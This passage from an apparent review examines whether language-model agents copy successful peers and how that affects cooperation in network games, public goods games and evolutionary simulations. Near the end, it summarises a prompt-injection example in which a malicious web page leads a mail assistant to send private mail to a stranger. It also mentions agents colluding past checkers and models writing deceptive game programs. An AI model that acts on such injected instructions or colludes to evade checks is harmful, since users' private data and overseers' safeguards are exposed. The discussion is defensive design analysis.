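Copying did not help these groups cooperate. Defectors earned significantly more than cooperators in both conditions, so a player who copied success usually copied defection. In a regression, cooperation was lower when earnings were visible, a difference roughly equivalent to a drop from 35% to 28%. The regression overstates the evidence for this drop because it treats 7,200 choices as independent, although they came from 144 people in nine groups. Grujić and Lenaerts found no significant difference between the two conditions in how often individual players cooperated. But van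 den Berg and colleagues (2015) and Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2017) also found that attention to others' success lowered cooperation.

People thus copy success in some settings, but not in the way that would make clusters of cooperators grow.

### Language models on the same networks

Han and colleagues repeated Rand and colleagues' experiment, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in rings of eight and 25 agents. They prompted each model to pretend to be a human participant, and after every round they gave it each neighbour's choices and earnings.

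People in the original experiment cooperated more on a fixed ring than when their partners changed. With two neighbours and b/c = 6, GPT-4 did the opposite. In the larger groups, GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time whatever the values of b/c and k. Its cooperation on the ring tended to rise one round and fall the next.

GPT-4 did respond to the payoffs, since it cooperated more in the larger groups when b/c was at least k. But copying successful neighbours probably does not explain this. Defectors earned more than cooperators on every ring, whereas among people cooperators earned more when b/c exceeded k. Agents that copied higher earners should have drifted towards defection, yet most GPT-4 agents kept cooperating.

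Han and colleagues also gave single agents four neighbours whose behaviour they controlled. All four cooperated for five rounds, and then defectors gradually replaced three of them. GPT-4 cooperated often at first, less often once one neighbour defected, and hardly at all when three did. An agent that copied its most successful neighbour would probably have switched to defecting as soon as the first defector appeared, since that neighbour was exploiting the others. The gradual decline looks more like conditional cooperation.

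Both models are several generations old. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tested nine somewhat newer open models on the 625-player grid from Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' experiment. They kept the payoffs of 7, 10 and 0, called the actions green and brown so that the models would be less likely to recognize the game, and told each agent to maximize its own earnings. They also told the agents that their neighbours were human, which changed the agents' behaviour substantially. Before each choice, an agent saw what it and its four neighbours had chosen and earned in the previous round.

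The models cooperated at very different rates. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used Meta's Llama 4 for the rest of the study because it came closest to the human average. Its overall cooperation resembles people's partly because they chose it for that resemblance. The table gives average cooperation, with the standard deviation between individuals in brackets.

| Network | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
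| Grid, fixed neighbours | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven network, changing neighbours | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

As with people, the shape of a fixed network made little difference to how often Llama 4 cooperated. Cooperation also fell early and then levelled off in both populations. But the agents on the grid differed far less than the students in how often they cooperated. If every agent had cooperated at random 29.1% of the time for 50 rounds, their cooperation rates would have had a standard deviation of about 6.4 points, close to the 6.9 observed. The agents also had little tendency to stick to a choice. They repeated their previous action 57.9% of the time, compared with 58.7% expected from random choices at the same average cooperation rate. Students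 repeated theirs 64.0% of the time, compared with an expected 53.5%.

The agents responded to their neighbours, but not as the students did. Their rate of cooperation depended on the share of neighbours who had just cooperated, usually more steeply than the students' did. On the grid, after an agent had cooperated, its chance of cooperating again differed from the students' by 39 percentage points on average. After an agent had defected, its response to its neighbours ran in the opposite direction to the students'.

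Replacing some of the Llama 4 agents with ones that chose at random brought the distribution of individual cooperation rates closer to the students'. The match was closest when half the agents chose at random. Very different behaviour can therefore produce similar levels of cooperation, so the level of cooperation in a network is poor evidence of whether its members copy one another.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues showed their agents each neighbour's earnings, but analysed only how the agents responded to cooperation. Researchers could still apply Grujić and colleagues' method to the records to test whether the agents copied their highest-earning neighbours. If the agents matched those neighbours no more often on the real grid than on rearranged ones, copying would be an unlikely explanation for the matches.

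### Network effects without copying

Language-model agents can cooperate more on one network than on another even when they cannot compare earnings. In Qiu (2025), *NetworkGames*, 50 agents running on a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each agent had one of 16 assigned personalities and chose separately whether to cooperate with each neighbour. It saw its past games with that neighbour, the neighbour's personality type and how often its neighbours in general had cooperated, but not its neighbours' earnings.

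Over 20 rounds, both agents cooperated in 47.8% of encounters on a regular network, where each agent had four neighbours. The figure was 45.6% on a network with a tenth of its links rewired and 36.7% on one with half rewired. After 100 rounds, it was still higher on the regular network (52.1%) than on the one with half its links rewired (44.4%).

Qiu's explanation, which resembles the theory of copying, is that tightly knit neighbourhoods protect cooperators while shortcuts let exploitation spread. However, Qiu's measurements of the networks do not fit this explanation. In the regular network, an agent's neighbours were less likely to be linked to one another than in either rewired network (a clustering coefficient of 0.09, compared with 0.34 and 0.14). Something else must account for the difference in cooperation, perhaps the unequal numbers of neighbours that rewiring creates.

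Information about neighbours affected cooperation more than the network did. When Qiu removed the neighbours' cooperation rate from the prompt, mutual cooperation fell from about 45% to about 25%. Removing the record of past games with the same partner had almost no effect. The agents seem to have followed their neighbours' general behaviour more than they reciprocated how each partner had treated them. They could do either without knowing which neighbours were successful.

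Assigned personalities had an even larger effect. In games between pairs, agents with a "feeling" personality cooperated 76.4% of the time and those with a "thinking" personality 21.7%. On a network with hubs, Qiu gave the five best-connected agents either a sociable, helpful personality or a commanding one. Mutual cooperation was 67.5% with the first and 28.0% with the second. Part of this difference comes directly from the hubs' own behaviour, because they take part in so many of the encounters. The difference also resembles the influence that hubs have in models of copying, but showing that other agents copied the hubs would require counting only encounters without a hub.

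### Copying without much regard to payoff

Language models do copy in other kinds of task. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) had groups of 16 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, search a 101-by-101 grid for the point with the highest payoff. For 15 rounds, each agent picked a point, received its payoff, and saw the past choices and payoffs of three neighbours. The researchers compared the agents with people who had done the same task on different grids in an earlier experiment by Mason and Watts.

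The search is not a social dilemma, because everyone who picks a given point gets the same reward, so an agent that copies a neighbour's choice takes nothing from that neighbour. The group loses only if too many agents settle on the same point before anyone has found a better one.

He and colleagues counted a choice as copying if it lay within three steps of any neighbour's previous choice. By this measure, the language models copied 77% of the time and people 54%. People who copied more tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.69, but the correlation was only 0.25 among the language models. Simple statistical programs that chose points by estimating where payoffs were likely to be high copied about as often as the language models, but their correlation was at least 0.87. He and colleagues conclude that the language models imitated positions largely regardless of what those positions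 earned.

The measure probably exaggerates how much the agents copied. By the last round, they were on average only two or three steps apart, so an agent that stayed where it was would often count as copying a neighbour. The low correlation is also indirect evidence, since it compares the earnings of frequent and infrequent copiers. A more direct test would be how often an agent moved towards its highest-earning neighbour rather than one of the other two.

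The agents also nearly always chose the centre of the grid first, in 7,677 of 7,680 cases. Adding a sentence that asked for a random first choice raised average payoffs by 9.4 points out of 100 and raised the correlation between copying and payoff to 0.42. When all agents start at the same point, their payoffs differ little, so this common start may account for part of their apparent indifference to payoff.

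Models' statements about copying are no better a guide. Wang and colleagues asked six families of models which of the three copying rules in their study they preferred. The models slightly favoured the rule based on both group and individual success and ranked the group-based rule last, although in theory the group-based rule does the most for cooperation. However, the models only answered a question and did not have to follow any of the rules in a game.

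### Models that barely adapt

Payoff-based copying requires an agent to change its behaviour when another agent does better. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested how much five commercial models adapt. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the total falls short of 120 units, a fair share of 20 each, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p. On average, the group does best by contributing nothing when p is below 0.5 and exactly 120 units when p is above 0.5.

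Groups of identical agents hardly responded to the risk. Grok 4.20 contributed far more than the fair share, while Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed close to it at every risk above zero. All except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed at zero risk, when there was nothing to protect. But when Huynh and colleagues asked in separate calls whether contributing or keeping the units would earn more on average, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly, and their answers changed with the risk.

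The models responded more to their partners. In games with partners that always gave the same amount, the partners' behaviour explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok, while the level of risk explained little. But the responses do not look like copying success. As long as p is below 1, whoever contributes less in any such game has a higher expected payoff than the others, so an agent that copied the most successful player would copy the smallest contributor.

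Games with five partners that never contributed are a good test of whether a model copies the most successful player. An agent that does so could give at most 4 units in the first round, before it had seen its partners' choices, and should then give nothing. The table shows how many units each model contributed before and after the target became impossible to reach.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
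| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.7 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.8 | 12.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.6 | 11.1 |

All five contributed well over 4 units on average. The first three stopped once the target was out of reach, which suggests that they were watching the total more than their partners' success. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 kept contributing even when their contributions could no longer help anyone. The prompt showed contributions but not earnings, so an agent had to work out by a simple subtraction that its partners were better off. Agents might copy more readily if the prompt displayed the earnings.

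Stating in the prompt that only the agent's own final payoff mattered changed behaviour more than the incentives did. With this instruction, Claude's contributions at zero risk fell from 20.9 units to 0.3 and Gemini's from 20.0 to 1.4. At a risk of 10%, both continued to give about the fair share, even though contributing to reach the target still lowered their expected payoff.

### Whether the rule has to be imposed

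None of these experiments shows a language model in a social dilemma copying neighbours with higher payoffs without being told to. The models respond to how many others cooperate, to their instructions and to assigned personalities, and GPT-4 and the five commercial models behaved in ways that copying based on payoffs would not predict. The evidence is incomplete, because no experiment has varied the neighbours' payoffs while keeping their choices the same. For now, a designer who wants agents to copy successful neighbours will probably have to supply that rule from outside the model.

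A direct test would need only two prompts. Suppose an agent on Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' grid has just cooperated, as did three of its four neighbours, while the fourth defected. In the first prompt, the defector earned 30 and the cooperating neighbours 21 each. In the second, the defector earned 10 and the cooperating neighbours 28 each. An agent that copies its highest-earning neighbour should defect after the first prompt and cooperate after the second, while a conditional cooperator should make the same choice after both.

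If models fail this test, a designer could write the rule into the prompt or have a separate program do the copying, as Huynh and colleagues did when they studied which models would spread. The prompt may well be enough, given how strongly a single sentence affected behaviour in the search task and in the collective-risk game. But the wording would matter, because an agent told to switch whenever a neighbour earned more would compare earnings much as the Fermi rule does, while one told to ignore its own earnings and choose between its neighbours' strategies would come closer to the vacancy rule, which is more favourable to cooperators.

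## What happens when successful agent strategies are copied across a population?

Several research teams use a separate program to copy successful strategies, so their results do not depend on whether language models copy success unprompted. A model writes strategies, the strategies play one another, and the program copies the ones that earned more. Each cycle of play and copying is called a generation.

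### Hundreds of users and three games

Willis and colleagues ran the largest of these simulations, using strategies written by Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. For each of three games, each model wrote 512 strategies under a "collective" instruction and 512 under a "selfish" one. Three quarters of the prompts replaced these words with synonyms, such as "altruistic" or "opportunistic".

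In the public goods game, a typical collective strategy from Claude contributes in the first round and keeps contributing as long as at least half of the other players do. If fewer do, it contributes only sometimes. A typical selfish strategy from GPT defects in the first round and permanently stops contributing after two consecutive rounds in which fewer than half of the others contributed. If everyone in a group uses this strategy, nobody ever contributes.

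All three games last 20 rounds. The public goods game doubles contributions. In the collective-risk game, each player either keeps one unit or gives it up, and everyone receives 2 units if at least half the group gives. In the shared-resource game, n players each take either 1/(2n) or 1/n of a common stock. If all take the smaller share, half the stock remains and grows back to its full size, but if all take the larger share, nothing is left for the remaining rounds.

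In every generation, the program puts the 512 simulated users into random groups of 4 or 64 until each has played four games. Each user may then copy the model and instruction of one other randomly chosen user, under the Fermi rule. Users who switch get a new strategy that matches their new model and instruction. Rare random changes of model or instruction keep every combination available.

Selection is weak in this simulation. A user whose payoff is 0.1 lower than another's, on a 0-to-1 scale, copies that user with a probability of 52.5%, while the higher-scoring user copies the lower-scoring one with a probability of 47.5%. But the simulation runs for 2,000 generations, so small advantages can add up. The table gives averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff a group could get and 100% at the highest.

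| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In the public goods game, welfare equals the share of units that players contribute, so contributions almost disappeared in the large groups. The 23% in the collective-risk game is just as bad, because a group of 64 in which nobody contributes scores 24%. That is slightly better than the worst outcome, in which the group falls one contributor short of the target and the contributions are wasted. In the shared-resource game, small groups harvested about 9.6 times the initial stock over the 20 rounds, and large groups about 2.4 times.

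### Why small groups do better

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups do better because of group selection. If half of all users choose the collective instruction, about 6% of random groups of four contain only such users, but almost no groups of 64 do. All-collective groups can earn so much that other users copy their members, even if collective users earn less than selfish ones in mixed groups.

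Lucky groupings are unlikely to be the main reason, at least in the public goods game. If every assistant either always contributed or never did, free-riders would take over in small groups too, as defectors do in any well-mixed population that plays the prisoner's dilemma. Willis and colleagues also ran the simulation with 16 games per generation instead of four, which reduces the effect of lucky groupings. The share of collective users stayed at 40%, and welfare was almost unchanged at 63%.

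A more likely reason is that the strategies respond to one another. In a group of four, a player who contributes one unit loses half a unit on net, and gains half a unit from each additional contributor. The player therefore breaks even if contributing leads one other player to contribute. In a group of 64, it would have to lead 31 others to do so.

The two conditions therefore differ in the incentive to contribute as well as in group size. Willis and colleagues kept the multiplier at 2, so a contributor's return on each unit fell from 0.5 to about 0.03. Keeping the return at 0.5 in a group of 64 would take a multiplier of 32. A simulation with that multiplier would help show how much of the collapse comes from the number of players and how much from the weaker incentive. The shared-resource game has a similar problem, because a player who takes the larger share removes an extra eighth of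 the stock in a group of four but only an extra 128th in a group of 64.

When Willis and colleagues raised the selection strength β from 1 to 4 in the public goods game, the share of collective users in groups of four fell from 40% to 18%, and welfare fell from 65% to 49%. In the shared-resource game, the share of collective users fell from 56% to 12%, but welfare rose slightly to 94%. At β = 4, 87% of users in this game had Gemini with the selfish instruction, and Gemini's selfish strategies preserve the stock well in small groups. In groups of 64, Gemini's strategies reached only about half of the possible welfare even when every player had the collective instruction. Users' choice of instruction therefore predicts the outcome poorly unless the model and group size are also known.

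The users copied random peers rather than network neighbours, and their assistants also played with random partners. In network theory, copying helps cooperation because cooperators meet one another more often than they would by chance, which random matching prevents. The assistants also had no reputations, contracts or mediators. We therefore cannot infer from the collapse in large groups what would happen if users copied acquaintances whose assistants also dealt with one another.

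### Contests between two players

Cooperation did much better in an earlier simulation of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write strategies under an aggressive, cooperative or neutral instruction. Twelve agents each played 1,000 rounds against every other agent, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The program then used a Moran process, which picks one agent to copy, favouring those with higher payoffs, and replaces a random agent with the copy. It repeated this until all twelve agents had the same instruction.

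Starting from equal numbers, aggressive agents took over in between 4% and 19% of runs, depending on the model and the style of prompt. If payoffs made no difference, they would have taken over in a third of runs, because each instruction would win in proportion to its initial share.

The starting mix matters because aggressive strategies do better against one another than cooperative strategies do against them. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies averaged 1.81 points a round against each other, 2.09 against cooperative strategies and 2.26 against neutral ones. Its cooperative strategies averaged 1.55 against aggressive ones and about 3 against cooperative and neutral ones. In a population with four agents of each kind, a cooperative agent therefore averages 2.47 points and an aggressive one 2.08. With eight aggressive agents and two of each other kind, all three kinds average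 1.94. Aggressive agents won 66% of the runs from that starting mix, almost exactly their initial share of 67%.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives the share of runs that aggressive agents won, as a range over all combinations of model and prompt. In the rows with errors, each choice had a 10% chance of being reversed.

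| Starting population | Expected by chance | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers, no errors | 33% | 4–19% | 2–27% |
| Equal numbers, errors | 33% | 15–37% | 14–40% |
| Two thirds aggressive, no errors | 67% | 35–66% | 12–65% |
| Two thirds aggressive, errors | 67% | 41–63% | 52–77% |

Without errors, aggressive agents never won more often than chance would predict. Errors removed much of the cooperative agents' advantage, partly by disrupting their cooperation with one another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies earned 2.99 points a round against one another without errors and 2.07 with them. But when two thirds of the agents were aggressive at the start, errors raised the aggressive agents' share of wins above the 67% expected by chance only for Google's two models.

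This experiment and the one with 512 users both included GPT-5.4 Mini, with opposite results. In the two-player game without errors, its cooperative agents won 70% of the runs under one prompt, the highest figure for any model. In groups of 64, the same model with the selfish instruction spread to 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective-risk game. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether the copying rule or the population size explains the conflict.

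The number of players in each game is a more likely explanation, because Willis and colleagues' 512 users got very different results in groups of 4 and 64 under the same copying rule. With two players, retaliation harms only the partner who defected. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies averaged 1.08 points a round against its cooperative strategies, which earned 3.00 against each other. In a group of 64, a player can punish a free-rider only by withholding its own contribution, which lowers the payoffs of the free-rider and every contributor by about 0.03 units each.

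Agents might also avoid bad partners before the first defection. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies games in which models write programs that can read their opponents' code before play. A program can therefore refuse to cooperate with any program that would not cooperate in return. The models wrote deceptive programs as well as cooperative ones, so reading a partner's code does not guarantee that the partner is honest.

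### Survivors who pass on advice

In the simulations of Willis and colleagues, the program copies an instruction exactly. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had tried a looser form of copying in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, with models from 2024. Twelve agents using the same model played the donor game for 12 rounds. A donor could give up any part of its resources, and the recipient got twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, so only third parties could reward generosity. After the last round, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies as advice before writing their own. This continued for ten generations.

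Claude 3.5 Sonnet's agents became much richer over the generations in three of five runs. In those three runs, the first generation gave away an average of 50% to 54% of its resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation needs a minimum level of initial generosity, although five runs are too few to confirm this. GPT-4o's agents became slightly poorer in all five runs. Some groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents improved at first, but their cooperation then collapsed.

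Selection may not have caused these trends, because the new agents changed the advice they received. In the best Claude run, newcomers were often more generous than the survivors who advised them, while GPT-4o's newcomers were often less generous. If Claude tends to make any advice more generous, donations could rise even when generosity does not help an agent survive. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) therefore includes a condition without selection. The equivalent in the donor game would be to choose survivors at random. If donations still rose, the rewritten advice would be the cause.

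Vallinder and Hughes also varied how much agents knew about one another. A donor normally saw how much its recipient had last given and to whom, how much that agent had given before that, and so on, up to three donations back. When donors saw only one donation, Claude's improvement was smaller and Gemini's disappeared. The shorter record reduced cooperation here, whereas Liu and colleagues' agents cooperated more with short histories, because the two records have different uses. In the donor game, an agent that sees only its partner's refusal to give cannot tell whether the partner was being selfish or was refusing to help a selfish agent.

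### Copying when agents can punish

In a variant of the donor game, agents could spend resources to take away twice as much from their partner. Claude's agents grew richer with this option, while Gemini's agents used it in 14% of their encounters and grew poorer.

Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, combined punishment with the Fermi rule. Eight agents running on Llama 3 70B met in two groups of four for a meal and split the bill equally. Ordering the expensive dish counted as defection, since the others shared its cost. The researchers assigned each agent one of four strategies:

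- cooperate and punish defectors;
- cooperate, punish defectors and also punish those who fail to punish;
- cooperate but never punish;
- defect until punished, then cooperate.

After each meal, an agent could copy any other agent's strategy, including that of an agent in the other group. When the researchers left the size of the punishment to the model, the strategy of defecting until punished took over. This outcome sustains itself because once every agent uses that strategy, none is left to punish defectors into cooperating. When punishing cost 1 point and took 3 or 6 points from the target, the punishing strategies replaced all others.

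The experiment was small, with a single run of ten meals for each of six conditions. With β = 1, an agent that trails another by 3 points copies it with a probability of 95%, so a few chance events can determine the outcome for all eight agents. None of the strategies keeps defecting after being punished, so punishment may look more effective than it would against strategies that do. The agents followed their assigned strategies without error, so the result mainly reflects the payoffs and the copying rule, not how Llama would have behaved without an assigned strategy.

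### Copying on a network

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, presented in 2026, comes closest to testing whether copying between neighbours spreads cooperation among language-model agents. In its experiment, 50 GPT-4o agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma on networks of different shapes. Their strategies are prompts, written in English, French or Hindi, that replicate and mutate over 100 generations.

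Cooperation survived on every network and in every language. It was highest on networks with a few well-connected hubs, as simulations with strong selection and total payoffs predict. It fluctuated widely on the complete network, where everyone is linked to everyone, and on the star, where every other agent is linked only to a central one. On a star, a change in the central agent's strategy affects everyone's payoff at once, and if agents copy only their neighbours, the others can copy only the central agent.

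On most of the networks, more cooperative agents earned more, but not on the complete network or the star. This suggests that reciprocity alone does not explain the cooperators' success, since agents can reciprocate just as well on a complete network. Clusters of cooperators, which a complete network cannot have, would explain the difference. The case for copying between neighbours is weaker if the agents could also copy strategies from elsewhere in the network. An experimenter could separate the two effects by keeping the network of games fixed and letting agents copy either their neighbours or random members of the population.

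The results also depended on the prompt language. Strategies in Hindi drifted towards defection, those in French fluctuated most, and those in English kept a balanced mix. Since all the agents ran on GPT-4o, the wording of a strategy must affect how agents play it, how it changes when it mutates, or both.

### When the size of the payoffs changes

Under the Fermi rule, multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number changes how readily agents copy one another, even though the best choice stays the same. With β = 0.1, an agent that trails another by 4 points has a 60% chance of copying it. Multiplying all payoffs by 10 raises that chance to 98%, and dividing them by 100 lowers it to barely above 50%.

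Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, compared five commercial models with a theoretical baseline of 100 agents that copy one another under the Fermi rule. Each agent in the baseline uses one of four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, play tit-for-tat, or repeat its last action after a good result and switch after a bad one. At the smallest payoffs, all four strategies coexist. As payoffs grow, constant defection takes over almost completely.

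The language models played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves, with payoffs ranging from a hundredth to a thousand times the original size. Overall, the models defected less as payoffs grew, while the baseline defected more. When payoffs were at least a quarter of their original size, 26% to 31% of the models' games most resembled constant defection. Over the same range, the share of constant defectors in the baseline rose from 45% to nearly 100%.

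The combined trend comes mainly from Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 Nano, which both cooperated more when payoffs were larger. Grok 4.20 mostly defected at the smallest payoffs, and its cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91% across the payoff sizes. GPT-5.4 Nano's ranged from 44% to 68%. Qwen3-235B cooperated slightly less when payoffs were larger. Han and colleagues treat the contrast with the baseline as descriptive, because strategies replace one another in the baseline, whereas the models never copied anyone.

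Anyone who automates the copying of successful agents has to account for how the unit of payment affects both selection and play. If the program compares raw payoffs, recording them in cents instead of dollars makes selection a hundred times stronger, and stronger selection reduced the share of collective users in most of Willis and colleagues' simulations. Rescaling payoffs before the comparison, as they did, solves that problem. But a model may still play differently when its prompt shows 200 instead of 2, so a population tested with one unit of payment may behave differently with another.

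## Can designers use limits and copying to make cooperation last?

A program that copies successful agents spreads whichever behavior earns the most, whether or not that behavior is cooperative. A designer who wants cooperation therefore has to change how agents respond to success, restrict what they can do, or change the game so that cooperation earns the most. The design also has to keep working even though developers and users can alter their agents whenever they would gain by it.

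### A copying rule inside each agent

The most elaborate copying design is in de Curtò and de Zarzà's *Theory-Grounded LLM Societies for Emergent Coordination*. In the main experiment, 40 agents running on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with about six neighbours, played a prisoner's dilemma for 50 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Every agent had a propensity to cooperate, a number between 0 and 1. In each round, the model generated a recommended action and a confidence level, a second call generated a critique of the recommendation, and a fixed formula combined the two. The agent then cooperated with a probability based on its propensity and the recommendation.

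After each round, the agent moved its propensity about 15% of the way towards a target. The target was a weighted average of three numbers:

- copying (40%), which moved closer to the neighbours' average propensity the more they had outearned the agent;
- the agent's own success (35%), which rose with its earnings per neighbour;
- advice (25%), which reflected the model's recommendation, its confidence and the agent's trust in it.

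For comparison, de Curtò and de Zarzà removed the first two parts and let the recommendation alone change the propensity. In the main run, cooperation peaked at 80% with the full rule and 55% with the recommendation alone. But over ten runs, the final cooperation rates were almost the same, at 60.8% and 59.6%.

De Curtò and de Zarzà say the full rule's advantage is its adaptability, because cooperation kept changing under it but settled under advice alone. Much of that change may be due to chance. If 40 agents each cooperate with a probability of 0.6, their cooperation rate has a standard deviation of 7.7 percentage points, and the observed standard deviation was 6.1. Under advice alone, agents ended up either always cooperating or always defecting, which leaves almost no room for random variation.

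The full rule also didn't protect cooperation better than advice alone. In round 30 of the main run, de Curtò and de Zarzà set the propensity of six agents to zero. Under the full rule, cooperation fell from about 68% to 45% within four rounds and took another four to get back to 63%. Under advice alone, it dipped from 55% to 50% and was at 52.5% two rounds later. The six agents could recover because they still followed the update rule. Agents whose developer had permanently removed the rule would be a harder test.

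Copying seems to have contributed little. When agents did nothing but copy under the Fermi rule, cooperation ended at 11.3%, compared with 49.3% when agents chose at random. This fits the theory of copying on networks. A partner's cooperation is worth 3.5 points on average and cooperating costs 1.5, so the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) is about 2.3, below the six neighbours each agent has.

The part of the rule that depends on the agent's own success favours cooperation. When an agent exploits all its neighbours and earns 5 points from each, the formula sets it a target of 92% cooperation, whereas ordinary reinforcement would strengthen the defection that earned the points. The model's advice also mattered. In single runs, raising the agents' average trust in the model from 0.10 to 0.65 raised final cooperation from 49% to 83%, and replacing Llama with DeepSeek-V3.2 or Qwen3-235B lowered it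 from 60% to 34%. The design therefore sustains cooperation largely because its rule favours cooperation and its model tends to recommend it.

### Showing agents how their peers fared

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, let the models decide whether to copy their peers. Their agents share a stock of fish. In each round, every agent chooses how hard to fish, consumes a fixed amount, and may pay to punish another agent. The prompt gives no payoff formula, so agents must infer the effects of their choices. They also see what a few randomly chosen peers did and how those peers fared. At the end of the round, each agent proposes a rule for the group in plain language, the agents vote, and the winning rule goes into everyone's next prompt. A run lasts at most 50 rounds and ends early if the stock collapses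 or an agent starves.

Gupta and colleagues then removed the information about peers' results, the vote, or both. Groups with neither lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Groups with only the peer information lasted 17.6 rounds, and groups with only the vote lasted 27.1. When the agents started with selfish attitudes, groups with only the vote lasted 38.2 rounds.

Seeing peers' results may have had little effect because the agents did not copy their successful peers. In the rule-based version of the simulation, a program copies strategies under the Fermi rule, but the language-model agents only read about other agents' outcomes and were free to ignore them. Or the agents may have copied successful peers, but this did not help because the agent that fishes hardest has the largest catch until the stock runs out. Recording how agents changed their effort after seeing a successful peer would show which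 explanation is right.

Voting was not reliable either. With voting alone, groups of GPT-4o agents lasted 16.7 rounds, about as long as groups with neither mechanism, while groups running on the other two models lasted 32.3 rounds.

### Agents that mirror a player

Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, simulated 1,024 players whose probability of contributing evolved over 10,000 generations. Each player had four partners per game, and AI agents replaced some of those partners. In a Michigan State University announcement about this research, *Can AI make society less selfish?*, Kish (2026) reported that AI agents can "override natural human greed" in a public goods game, but the study involved neither people nor language models.

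Hintze and Adami compared three policies. Under the first, the agents always contributed. This raised total contributions but did not make the players more willing to contribute, because a free-rider gets as much from an agent's contribution as a contributor does. Under the second, players controlled how often the agents around them contributed. They had the agents contribute and kept their own money. Under the third, agents contributed with the same probability as the player. Only this policy made contributing worthwhile at lower multipliers.

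If a player has k partners and a share ρ of them are mirrors, each unit the player contributes brings in ρk more units on average. The player gets back r/(k + 1) of each unit, where r is the multiplier. Contributing therefore pays when

r ≥ (k + 1)/(1 + ρk)

For a player with four partners to break even by contributing, the multiplier has to be at least 5 if none of the partners is a mirror, 2.5 if one is, and about 1.7 if two are. In the four-player game with doubled contributions, a player needs only one mirror among three partners to break even.

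A mirror matches the player's choice regardless of what that choice earned, so it does not copy success. It works more like tit-for-tat within a single round, which requires advance information about the player's choice. In repeated games, it could use the player's choice from the previous round instead.

The simulation also gives each game one central player, whom all the mirrors follow. Real groups may contain several people who make different choices. If three people play with one mirror that follows one of them at random, each unit contributed brings in only a third of a unit more on average. The contributor then gets back 0.67 of each unit, so one mirror is no longer enough to make contributing profitable. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, ran an online experiment in which groups of three people played a repeated public goods game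 with a bot. They conclude that the behaviour of group members drives cooperation, whether or not a member is an AI. If so, a mirroring agent would not have to pass as a person to influence people.

### Limits as a safety measure

In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should treat limits on agents as "design variables" instead of obstacles. A developer can limit an agent's information, computation, authority or available actions, then combine several limited agents into a system that can do more than any one of them.

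Hyland and colleagues' main example is an assistant that reads private mail, browses the web and sends messages. A malicious web page could contain instructions that lead the assistant to send the mail to a stranger. If three agents do these jobs separately, private information must pass between agents before it leaves the system, and a fourth agent can check it on the way. Hyland and colleagues accept that such a system may be less capable for the same amount of computing.

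Hyland and colleagues argue for this but did not test it experimentally. They list fair comparisons between systems of limited agents and single general models as an open problem. They also concede that limited agents might collude, or combine their abilities into a dangerous one that none of them has alone. The whole system may be unsafe even if every agent meets its own specification.

Adding checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three checkers each miss one unsafe message in ten. If their errors are independent, one unsafe message in a thousand gets past all three, but if they all miss the same messages, one in ten does. Copies of a single model are likely to miss many of the same messages.

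The proposal also has a different aim from the theories of cooperation between limited players. In the mail example, all the agents work for the same user, and the limits are meant to prevent harm. Cooperation between them can even be dangerous, for instance if the checker approves whatever the mail reader passes on. Restricting an agent's access to mail also does not make it a less sophisticated player, because it can still count rounds or remember an old defection. Liu and colleagues' experiments on history length come closer to testing whether limits promote cooperation. In those experiments, the effect of shortening the history depended on the model, the game and what the shorter history left out.

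### Changing the game instead of the agents

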